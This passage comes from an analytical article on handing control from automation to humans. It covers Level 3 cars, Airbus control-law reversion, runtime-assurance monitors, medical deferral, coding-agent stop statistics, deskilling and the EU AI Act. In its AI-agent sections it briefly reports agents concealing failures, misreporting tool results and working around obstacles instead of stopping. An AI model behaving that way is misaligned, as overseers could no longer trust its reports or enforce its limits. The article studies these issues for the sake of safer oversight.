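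These measurements aren't interchangeable, because watching a video, steering steadily and looking at the road are different tasks. But they all suggest that drivers take control several seconds, and sometimes much longer, before they are ready to use it well. A driver who responds in three seconds is quick by the usual measure but may still be poorly prepared. The ten seconds in Regulation 157 are enough for most drivers to take hold of the wheel, but leave a distracted driver little time to understand busy traffic.

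### Car and aircraft side by side

The table compares a Level 3 car under Regulation 157 with an Airbus airliner that changes from normal to alternate law.

| | Level 3 car | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop, except after severe failures | None before the reversion |
| Time before harm | Often seconds at motorway speed | Often a minute or more in cruise; seconds near the ground |
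| Training | A driving licence, usually with no takeover training | Training on the aircraft type and regular simulator sessions |
| Operators | One | Two |
| What returns to the human | All the driving, though emergency braking and stability control remain | Part of the task; the computers still move the surfaces and often hold the flight path |
| If nobody responds | The car stops | The aircraft flies on without some protections |

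Drivers get more notice than pilots, but a mistake after the handover can cause harm much sooner in a car. Suppose a driver takes over at 130 km/h in the middle of the lane, 0.8 metres from the marking on each side, and lets the car point one degree off course. It drifts sideways at 36.1 × sin 1° ≈ 0.63 metres per second and reaches the marking in 1.3 seconds. Pilots in cruise usually have time to correct a first mistake if they recognise it. On flight 447, the sustained stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

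Doing nothing also has different consequences in an aircraft and a car. The pilots of flight 447 could have left the stick alone and waited for the airspeed readings to return, but somebody would eventually have had to manage the aircraft's speed and land it. A stopped car needs no driver, though it may be in a lane of fast traffic. The regulation calls for the car to stop in the least risky place it can reach, which can be its own lane in heavy traffic or after a failure.

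The largest design difference is how much of the task returns to the human. Alternate law returns only part of it. When a Level 3 system hands over, the regulation forbids it to switch automatically to continuous steering or speed assistance, and allows at most brief steering help that fades out. This rule avoids a dangerous mode confusion, in which the driver believes the car is still driving when it is only assisting, but it also gives the driver the whole task when their understanding of the traffic is poorest.

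In December 2025, during work on Regulation 185, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed allowing an automated system to fall back to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Such a car would resemble an aircraft in alternate law, and its driver would have similar difficulty knowing which functions remained.

### Is Level 3 handover workable?

Google's self-driving car project tested a motorway system with employees in 2013. John Krafcik, head of its successor Waymo, said in 2017 that they had napped, put on make-up and used their phones while using it. After these tests, the company gave up on systems that needed a human to take over and concentrated on cars that needed no driver.

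Critics of Level 3 can also cite research on attention. If drivers need 15 seconds or more to regain a normal view of the road, a ten-second handover may return control before they are ready. Bainbridge's reasoning suggests that better automation could make this worse, because drivers would have fewer unexpected takeovers to learn from. They would still practise ordinary takeovers at motorway exits, but pilots cannot practise reversions in this way.

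Supporters of Level 3 can answer that the driver does not have to prevent the accident, because the car must keep driving, avoid collisions and stop if necessary. The car also tells the driver when to pay attention, whereas a Level 2 driver has to notice the system's mistakes unaided. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten, Gustavsson and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people do this on a track with a highly reliable assistance system. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit a stationary car or a large bag although they were looking at it, apparently because they expected their own car to avoid it. If Level 3 is unsafe because people are poor fallbacks, replacing it with Level 2 does not remove the problem.

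The supporters' argument is convincing only if the car can stop safely without help. At 60 km/h in a traffic jam, the vehicles behind are also slow, so stopping adds little danger. At 130 km/h, stopping in a lane is much more dangerous, so the driver's response matters more. Severe failures weaken the argument at any speed, because they can remove both the driver's advance warning and some of the car's ability to stop safely.

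The conditions that make Level 3 safest also made it hard to sell. Mercedes' Drive Pilot, which Germany approved in 2021, could eventually reach 95 km/h there but only about 60 km/h in the United States, according to Carscoops. It cost German buyers between €5,000 and €9,000 and worked mainly in slow motorway traffic in good weather, according to the Chinese news report *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). Mercedes dropped it from the S-Class in January 2026 and later from the EQS. This removed the only system on privately owned cars in the United States that let the driver look away, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

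*BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series and blames weak demand. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its own Level 3 system before selling it. 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) attributes this to cost, technical difficulty and uncertain demand, and notes that Level 3 makes manufacturers bear higher testing costs and legal risks. By contrast, China approved two Level 3 models for trials in December 2025.

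These withdrawals are weak evidence about safety, since the reported reasons are mostly commercial. But they show how hard it is to build a system that is useful enough to buy and can operate without its driver. BMW is still developing Level 3. Mercedes had told WardsAuto that it was working on a version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), but in November 2026 its technology chief said it planned to skip Level 3 for Level 4, with production cars after 2030.

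## Which AI systems are already built to hand over control?

Some AI flight controllers run alongside a simpler controller that can replace them, some medical models pass uncertain cases to a doctor, and coding agents pause for their users' input. Of these, only the flight controllers normally have another program ready to take over. The others hand work directly to a person, who usually has much more time to respond than a pilot or driver does.

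| Design | Who or what receives control | Notice | Simpler automatic layer before a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | A verified controller, or sometimes a person | Often a fraction of a second, which is enough for a computer | Yes |
| Deferral | A doctor or other expert | The case waits until the expert is free | Usually not |
| Agent that stops to ask | The user | The agent waits for an answer | Usually only limits that block certain actions |
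| Agent that a user interrupts | The user | None needed, because the user chooses the moment | Usually only limits that block certain actions |

### Runtime assurance

A neural network may fly an aircraft well in every test and still do something dangerous in a situation its training did not cover. Runtime assurance lets engineers use such a network without proving it is always safe. A monitor checks where the aircraft is heading and, if necessary, switches to a simple, verified controller while that controller can still keep the aircraft within its limits.

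The design grew out of the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s to upgrade control software safely while it was running (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, 1998). Lui Sha, one of those engineers, set out the general principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

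Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast but unproven program sorts the list, and the system checks the result before using it. If the result is wrong, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead. The final output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

Airbus also protects its aircraft with different computers, but Sha emphasized simplicity more than difference. Foo's slides on the paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, explain that reliability depends mainly on a simple core that can perform the critical functions. Adding more copies of a neural network would help little because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, copies can share the same design fault.

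### When to switch

A flight controller is harder to check than a sorted list, because a command that looks harmless now can make an accident unavoidable a few seconds later. The monitor therefore has to predict what would happen if the backup took over immediately. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a condition that in simplified notation is

h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T, and h_b(x(T)) ≥ 0

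Here x(t) is the aircraft's predicted state after the backup has flown it for t seconds. The function h is negative whenever the aircraft breaks a limit, such as a minimum altitude. The function h_b is zero or positive only in states where the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, such as level flight. The aircraft must therefore stay within its limits throughout the recovery and finish in one of these states.

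Suppose an aircraft is descending at speed w towards a minimum altitude. The backup takes τ seconds to respond, then pulls up with a net upward acceleration a. Before the descent stops, the aircraft loses

d = wτ + w²/2a

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and an upward acceleration of 10 m/s², an aircraft needs 150 metres of height to stop a descent of 50 metres per second, and 550 metres to stop one of 100 metres per second. A monitor that always switched at 200 metres would act 50 metres earlier than necessary in the first case and 350 metres too late in the second.

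ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), better known as F3269, distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In this example, the limit is the minimum altitude, and the threshold is 150 or 550 metres above it. If the aircraft crosses the limit, the runtime assurance system has failed, whatever the neural network did.

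The standard calls the unproven part the complex function. The parts around it are an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Engineers have to develop these surrounding parts to the level of rigour that the safety assessment requires. The system covers only dangers that the monitor can detect and a recovery function can handle.

ASTM wrote the standard mainly for drones, and it allows a human to act as the recovery function. Relying on a human makes the threshold much larger. With the four-second delay that the FAA assumes for a pilot in cruise with the autopilot on, the aircraft in the example would need 325 metres instead of 150. That figure also assumes that the pilot chooses the right response.

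Like direct law, the backup is simpler than the controller it replaces, but it has to keep the aircraft safe without a pilot's help. An Airbus normally reverts because a sensor or computer has failed, while a runtime assurance monitor can switch to the backup even when every component is working, if the aircraft is heading toward an unsafe state.

False data can defeat either system. The input manager therefore compares independent measurements using a model of how the aircraft behaves, which might have exposed the X-31's false airspeed. ASTM allows the monitor to return control to the complex function once that function behaves acceptably, while *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable before switching back. The F-35 at Hill shows why a designer should limit rapid switching back and forth.

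### Tests in flight and in simulation

Singletary and colleagues tested a version of runtime assurance on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the software enforced limits on load factor, altitude and position, alone and in combination. The pilot tried to break the limits, and the aircraft stayed within them every time.

The software blended the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching abruptly between them. A factor λ set the mixture, from 0 (full pilot control) to 1 (full backup control). The pilot kept some control near a limit and felt no change elsewhere. This resembles Airbus's envelope protection, except that the software calculates the limits by predicting a recovery.

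The software is designed to supervise neural networks too, but in these flights it supervised only a human. The tests are good evidence that the monitor and backup work on a real fighter. The 14 scenarios are weaker evidence of how the software would handle a neural network, which might approach the limits in ways a test pilot would not think of trying.

A simulation study of an F-18, *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), did include a neural network, which had learned by trial and error to recover the aircraft from upsets. It was combined with a conventional controller and a filter that limited how far and how fast the control surfaces could move. This combination gave the best overall results in the upset trials. But such a filter does not check whether the aircraft can still recover, so it offers a weaker guarantee than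 the switching condition above.

In its VENOM programme, the US Air Force began flying AI-controlled F-16s with a pilot on board as a fallback. The Debrief reports that during tests in June 2026, the pilot could change between the normal controls and the AI "with the flip of a switch". The pilot is watching and chooses when to take over, which is easier than responding to an unexpected handover.

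### What aviation regulators accept

Runtime assurance could let manufacturers use neural networks that they cannot certify by ordinary methods. Those methods trace each line of software back to a requirement, which nobody can do for the thousands of weights in a network. By late 2026, regulators in Europe and the United States saw fallback as a promising way to reduce the risk but had not accepted it as a general route to approval for the most critical functions.

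How much evidence a function needs depends on its design assurance level, which is A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at aircraft and equipment manufacturers, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B. They add that a learned component's level is not lowered merely because it is part of a larger system. This is somewhat at odds with the ASTM approach, which relies on the parts around the learned component for most of the safety evidence.

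EASA has been moving towards systems with less human involvement. Its June 2026 draft guidance covers reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error method in the F-18 study) and operations in which the human is remote or absent. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants regulators to ask how alerts, override and training work, and whether the human's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong.

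The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its first example was an advisory tool from Collins Aerospace that uses a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude. The tool is level D, and the pilot can ignore it, so the fallback is to carry on flying. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, leaves runtime assurance as a research topic. One of its questions is why a second system that can guarantee safe performance should be only a backup.

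The usual answer is that the backup does less. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers need not provide the same functions. A backup that only levels the wings and climbs can be safe even if it can't complete the flight. The FAA's question is still a useful test, because if the simple system is nearly as good, the neural network adds risk for little benefit.

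Research for the FAA has since gone further than its policy. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses runtime assurance as one way to reduce risk, but concludes that certification needs significant advances. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical level A system that uses cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline after landing. The study, which is not FAA policy, considers one version that a human can override and another with no human at all.

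A joint standard from SAE International and the European body EUROCAE may bring the two regulators closer. A draft they presented (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) covered nothing above level C and excluded networks that keep learning in service. It also left out human factors, so it would not specify how a person should take over. The standard was due in mid-2026, but *GURU* (2026), a November paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, still describes it as in development.

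### Deferral

A model that reads medical scans can handle the clear cases and pass the others to a doctor. Each case is separate, so the model doesn't have to hand over a moving vehicle. It should defer when

expected cost of the model's errors > expected cost of the doctor's errors + cost of asking

C. K. Chow published an early version of this rule in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems that could reject a case instead of guessing.

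Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a scan shows cancer. Missing a cancer counts as a loss of 100 units, and recalling a healthy patient for more tests counts as a loss of 5. The expected loss is then 100p if the model clears the patient and 5(1 − p) if it recalls the patient. Asking a radiologist has an expected loss of 1 unit per scan, made up of an average of 0.5 from the radiologist's errors and 0.5 for the radiologist's time.

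| Estimated probability of cancer | Cost of clearing | Cost of recalling | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 4.98 | Clear the patient |
| 3% | 3 | 4.85 | Ask the radiologist, for 1 unit |
| 90% | 90 | 0.5 | Recall the patient |

The model should defer when p is between 1% and 80%. This range depends on how well the radiologist does on the deferred scans, which are likely to be harder than average. If the radiologist's errors on them add a loss of 2 units instead of 0.5, the total loss from deferring is 2.5, and the range shrinks to between 2.5% and 50%.

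The rule also requires a calibrated model, meaning that about 3% of the scans it rates at 3% show cancer. If the model rates 10,000 scans at 0.5% when the true figure is 3%, it clears them all and misses 300 cancers instead of the predicted 50. The loss is 30,000 units, compared with 10,000 for asking a radiologist about every scan. If it rates the scans at 3% when the true figure is 0.5%, it sends all 10,000 to the radiologist, which doubles the loss from clearing them.

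Overconfidence is the more dangerous error here because it doesn't trigger a request for help. The frozen probes on flight 888T caused a similar problem, since the aircraft gave no warning that it had lost stall protection. A model can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident for one type of scanner or group of patients.

One remedy is CoDoC, a system that Google DeepMind researchers and their colleagues described in 2023. It learns from past cases where doctors outperform the model, instead of trusting the model's stated confidence. On past British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with doctors' usual readings, without missing more cancers. The researchers did not test it on new patients.

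PRAIM, a study published in 2025, provides evidence from the actual care of 463,094 women in Germany's breast screening programme. The software labelled scans it rated clearly normal and left uncertain ones unlabelled. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when using it.

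Two radiologists still read every scan, so the study does not show that software could safely clear patients alone. The radiologists also chose when to use the software, which makes the evidence weaker than that from a randomised trial. Still, the results suggest that a model can usefully sort cases by confidence, and that it can help to have the model flag a doctor's decision for review as well as refer cases to a doctor.

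### Agents that stop to ask

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It can stop because it has finished, because it needs something from the user, or because the user interrupts it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best public figures on how often agents stop. It covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and other agents built on its models.

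By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users turned off these approvals completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the time between the agent starting work and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and intervening, although experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks.

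The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who returns after a turn that long has to work out what the agent has done before giving useful directions.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 stops by Claude Code and 500,000 interruptions by users according to their cause.

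| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
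| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Most of these stops were unlike a reversion, because the agent needed a preference or a piece of information and could continue once it had an answer. Only 11% of stops were requests for approval. Interruptions are also a poor measure of the agent's mistakes, since some users interrupted because they had received enough help.

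The figures do not show how often the agent should have stopped but carried on, because, as with an overconfident medical model, such a failure produces no request to count. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. In a separate document on trustworthy agents, Anthropic says that getting agents to pursue the goals users intend is an unsolved problem and that an agent needs to know when to ask. Agents that pass work to other agents make this harder, because the user can no longer follow one sequence of actions.

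Anthropic's wider sample covered almost a million actions by agents from many customers. About 80% came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a human. Claude made these estimates and tended to overstate human involvement. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible.

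A coding agent can usually wait safely for an answer, much as a car can stop safely in a traffic jam. Waiting is less safe if the agent is halfway through changing the settings on a live system. Permission limits can prevent a forbidden action, but they can't finish or undo the changes.

*GURU* describes agents with a fuller fallback, based on Simplex. A rules engine decides when to replace an agent's output with output from a validated program, such as one that calculates orbits or keeps aircraft apart. Agents that work together need more than separate fallbacks because, as *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) notes, individually safe actions may conflict. The approach also requires a validated program that can do the task. No such program exists for most of what people ask coding agents to write, so the unfinished work goes directly back to the user.

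## How far does the aircraft model carry over to AI?

Layered reversion requires a way to detect faults and a simpler fallback that still works. Many AI systems have neither. The aircraft model is therefore a better guide to what should happen after an AI system hands over control than to when it should hand over.

### What AI designers can borrow

When an A330 loses its airspeed readings, it drops stall protection but still holds its flight path, because the accelerometers and gyroscopes keep working. To copy this design, engineers need to know which inputs each function depends on. They mostly don't know this for a language model, because a single network does everything from reading the request to planning the work, but they do know it for the tools and permissions around the model. If a coding agent can no longer run its tests, the surrounding software could withdraw its permission to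 change a live system but still let it read files and draft code. This would be much like alternate law, and it would not depend on the model detecting the problem.

Airbus also made its secondary computers simpler than the primary ones and built them differently. Runtime assurance similarly backs up a neural network with a simpler program, but that program must be able to do the essential part of the job. Where no such program exists, a company might keep a second AI model in reserve. That helps if the first model's servers go down, but it helps less if the first model makes mistakes, because the second may be just as complex and may have learned from much of the same data. Similarly, the B-2's four flight control computers all used the same false air data.

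A crew also needs to know what the aircraft has lost. Writing about flight 447 in *The limits of almost totally safe systems*, Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) warn that advances in technology tempt people to build systems that their operators cannot understand. AI agents add to the problem because their stream of plans, tool calls and reasoning is often too dense and too fast for a user to follow, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They add that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. The message ALTN LAW is hard to interpret, but the pilot can trust it because fixed logic produces it. Users can't trust an agent's summary of its own work in the same way, so separate software should record which checks failed to run and which permissions the agent has lost.

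Alternate law holds the aircraft's path while the pilots work out what has happened. The equivalent for an AI agent is to stop at a point where its work is consistent. An agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database should finish the move or undo it before asking a question. A returning user still has to learn what the agent has done. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls support for this re-entry "a functional requirement, not an ethical garnish". It suggests requiring designers of high-risk systems to document how a person would regain control.

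Restoring the automation should take a deliberate act. On flight 447, the autopilot could not re-engage by itself and stayed off until impact, but the flight director bars came back without any action by the crew and may have encouraged the pilot to keep climbing. For an AI agent, the obvious safeguard is to ask the user before restoring a lost permission. This works only if the user thinks about the request. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Something similar happened at Tallinn, where each of the crew's four resets restored normal law and made the next one seem routine. Requests to restore an agent's permissions should therefore be rare and should show how often the same fault has already occurred.

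### Errors without a warning

An A330 compares three airspeed measurements and rejects one that differs too much from the other two, but an AI model's answer usually has no second measurement to compare it with. A model can also describe an invented court case as fluently as a real one. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people cannot reliably catch such errors by reviewing outputs alone, and agents sometimes misreport what their tools returned.

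Designers can try to create a useful disagreement by running several copies of a model and comparing the answers. This catches random slips but not mistakes that the copies share. Suppose each copy is wrong on 10% of tasks. If their errors were independent, three copies would all be wrong on

0.1³ = 0.1%

of tasks. Now suppose that 4% of tasks mislead every copy, and that on the remaining 96% each copy independently makes an error 6.25% of the time. Each copy is still wrong on 10% of tasks overall, but all three are wrong on

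0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625³ ≈ 4%

That is forty times as often, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 4%. These figures are invented, but the two probes that froze near Pamplona caused the same kind of failure.

Airbus can reduce this risk by comparing a sensor's readings with those from a different kind of instrument. AI developers can do something similar for certain tasks, for example by running a program the AI wrote or looking up a court case it cited. When advice takes years to show results, developers may have nothing to check it against in time.

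Organisations can at least measure how many errors get through. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes regular detection tests for people who review work with the help of an automated checker. If the testers know where the errors are, they can see whether reviewers defer to the checker and whether the checker has silently stopped working. These tests can reveal a weakness in the review process as a whole, but reviewers can't use them to find out whether a particular answer in their daily work is wrong.

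An AI agent may also work around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude has done this. Something outside the agent therefore has to enforce its limits.

### Work too fast for a person

Direct law works only if a pilot can do by hand what the computers were doing. That was impossible on the X-29, because the aircraft diverged faster than a person could respond. Some AI work is also too fast for a person, because it produces more than a person can check. If an agent writes 2,000 lines of code an hour and a careful reviewer can check 200, an eight-hour day leaves 14,400 lines unchecked, enough for nine more days of reviewing.

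An unstable aircraft needs continuous control, but a company can delay releasing code that nobody has read, or have the agent write less. The lack of a direct law therefore causes delay and expense but need not be dangerous. It becomes dangerous when the work cannot wait. If an AI system that screens a bank's card payments starts making mistakes, the staff cannot take over by checking thousands of payments a minute themselves. They could switch to a few fixed rules, such as blocking unusually large payments, but these would stop some honest customers and miss some fraud.

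This fallback is more like the X-29's analogue computers than direct law, because another machine takes over and does a simpler version of the job. A person still has to decide when to switch and how long the bank can operate that way. Staff can practise those decisions, even though they could never practise screening by hand.

### Skill after the AI is switched off

People who could still do the work themselves may get worse at it while an AI helps them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according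 to the date of the examination. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

| | Before AI, unaided | After AI, unaided | After AI, with its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the overall drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

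The comparison over time was not randomised, and AI was not the only thing that had changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination lasted. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised caution about blaming the AI alone.

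The last column of the table gives another reason for doubt. An analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. But the doctors in Poland found adenomas less often with AI than the same group had without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Perhaps their skill had fallen so far that AI made up only part of the loss. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the later detection rates, both with and without AI, even if the doctors' skill had not declined.

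Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the tool. To rule out other changes over time, they also argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months, which fits a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. A doctor who has stopped concentrating might recover quickly, without the retraining that a lost skill requires.

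The study is therefore reasonable evidence that unaided performance can drop after AI is introduced, but weak evidence of lasting skill loss. It also provides little evidence about harm to patients. Doctors found the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, but these were too rare for a firm comparison.

Gan and Gan conclude that no existing evidence isolates whether a change in practice alters a person's later ability to find errors on their own. They cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance affected how well people learned a programming library, and the results depended on how people used the AI. That experiment concerns skills people are still acquiring.

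Mitchell and colleagues raise a further possibility that has no counterpart in an A330. Developers often train AI models on human feedback, and if the people giving it have become worse judges, the next model may learn from their mistakes.

### Why better AI can leave a weaker reserve

An organisation has less reason to keep its reviewers skilled as its automated checker improves. Suppose that practice raises the share of errors a reviewer catches unaided from 50% to 80%, and that the same rates apply to the errors the checker misses. If the checker misses 20 of every 100 errors, a practised reviewer catches six more of them than an unpractised one. If it misses only one in 100, the average gain is 0.3. But if the checker fails completely, the gain is 30, however good the checker normally is.

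Gan and Gan express this as a condition on m, the probability of missing an error while the checker works:

∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0

Here K is human skill and G is the checker's precision. The condition means extra skill prevents fewer misses when the checker is more precise. The paper then calculates how much practice an organisation would pay for if it weighed the cost of training against the cost of errors.

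| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

These results come from a model, not measurements. With the best checker, the organisation keeps no routine practice, even though it foresees the loss of skill, and its total expected cost is still lower than with a worse checker. Complacency is therefore not the only reason for a weak reserve, and a regulator who wants people to be able to take over may have to set a minimum. With the best checker, keeping enough skill to detect at least half of all errors during any failure raises the modelled cost by about 15%.

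Retraining after the failure comes too late for the first decisions. If people lose 10% of their skill in each period and new training takes four periods to count, existing skill has to survive three rounds of loss. The organisation must then start with

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

times the skill it needs.

Some industries already require a minimum amount of practice. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. This maintains ordinary flying skills, but on an Airbus it gives almost no practice in degraded laws. The rules for US nuclear reactor operators come closer to what AI oversight would need. Each quarter, operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts. Each year, they must pass an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, in a simulator if necessary. An operator who falls short on shifts must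 complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. An equivalent for AI would have reviewers regularly work without the checker, on cases that include the errors it tends to miss.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the people who built it.

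Flight 447 is one of Elish's main examples. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation, and a typical one didn't mention the known problem with the airspeed probes until its second half. Elish also thinks certification helps shift blame to pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. When the handover itself causes the problem, no component has officially failed, so only the pilot is left to blame.

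Elish mistakenly writes that the autopilot overrides the pilot in normal law. Envelope protection does this, whether the autopilot is on or off, but her argument about blame doesn't depend on the difference. A more serious problem is that the blame did not stay with the pilots. The BEA addressed many of its recommendations to training and equipment, and a French court convicted Airbus and Air France in 2026, a judgment Airbus is contesting. Elish limits her claim to public perceptions, mainly in the United States, so a conviction in France does not refute it, but it does show that blame can shift after the first accounts of an accident.

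Elish herself gives a counterexample, in which the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused six known overdoses. The machine gave its operators no sign of the overdoses, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the accidents became public, almost two years after the first one. People probably blame operators more readily when an accident is sudden and public and the operators seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

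A person who approves an AI agent's actions is in a bad position because the log shows that they clicked "approve", but not whether they had the time or knowledge to judge what they were approving.

None of this makes human oversight a bad idea. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because society cannot do the same with a machine. The disagreement is over whether appointing an overseer gives that person any real control. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* suggests that before blaming the nearest human, investigators should ask whether that person had a fair chance to take over.

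For flight 447, the test divides responsibility between the pilots and the manufacturer, because other crews survived the same failure but these pilots had practised for it only at low altitude.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act addresses part of Elish's objection by placing duties on the companies that develop high-risk systems. The current text of *Article 14* (European Commission) requires them to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and bring it to a halt "in a safe state".

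Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not help much, as Gan and Gan cite research that found this bias even in experts and found that training and instructions had not prevented it. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This resembles comparing two sensors and has the same weakness if both people defer to the same AI output.

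Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults, which developers may achieve with redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". Recital 75 of the Act describes these plans as ways for a system to interrupt its operation safely when it detects certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries. This is close to a reversion, but the Act is much less specific than aviation rules. It does not set a permitted frequency for each class of failure or list what a degraded system must still be able to do. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but Gan and Gan point out that it doesn't specify how to maintain that competence once AI does the routine work.

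Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

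The same regulation affects aircraft indirectly, because the EU must now take the requirements in Articles 14 and 15 into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. An aircraft in flight cannot come to a halt in a safe state, so those rules would have to require something else, such as a backup that can keep the aircraft flying until a person is ready to take over.
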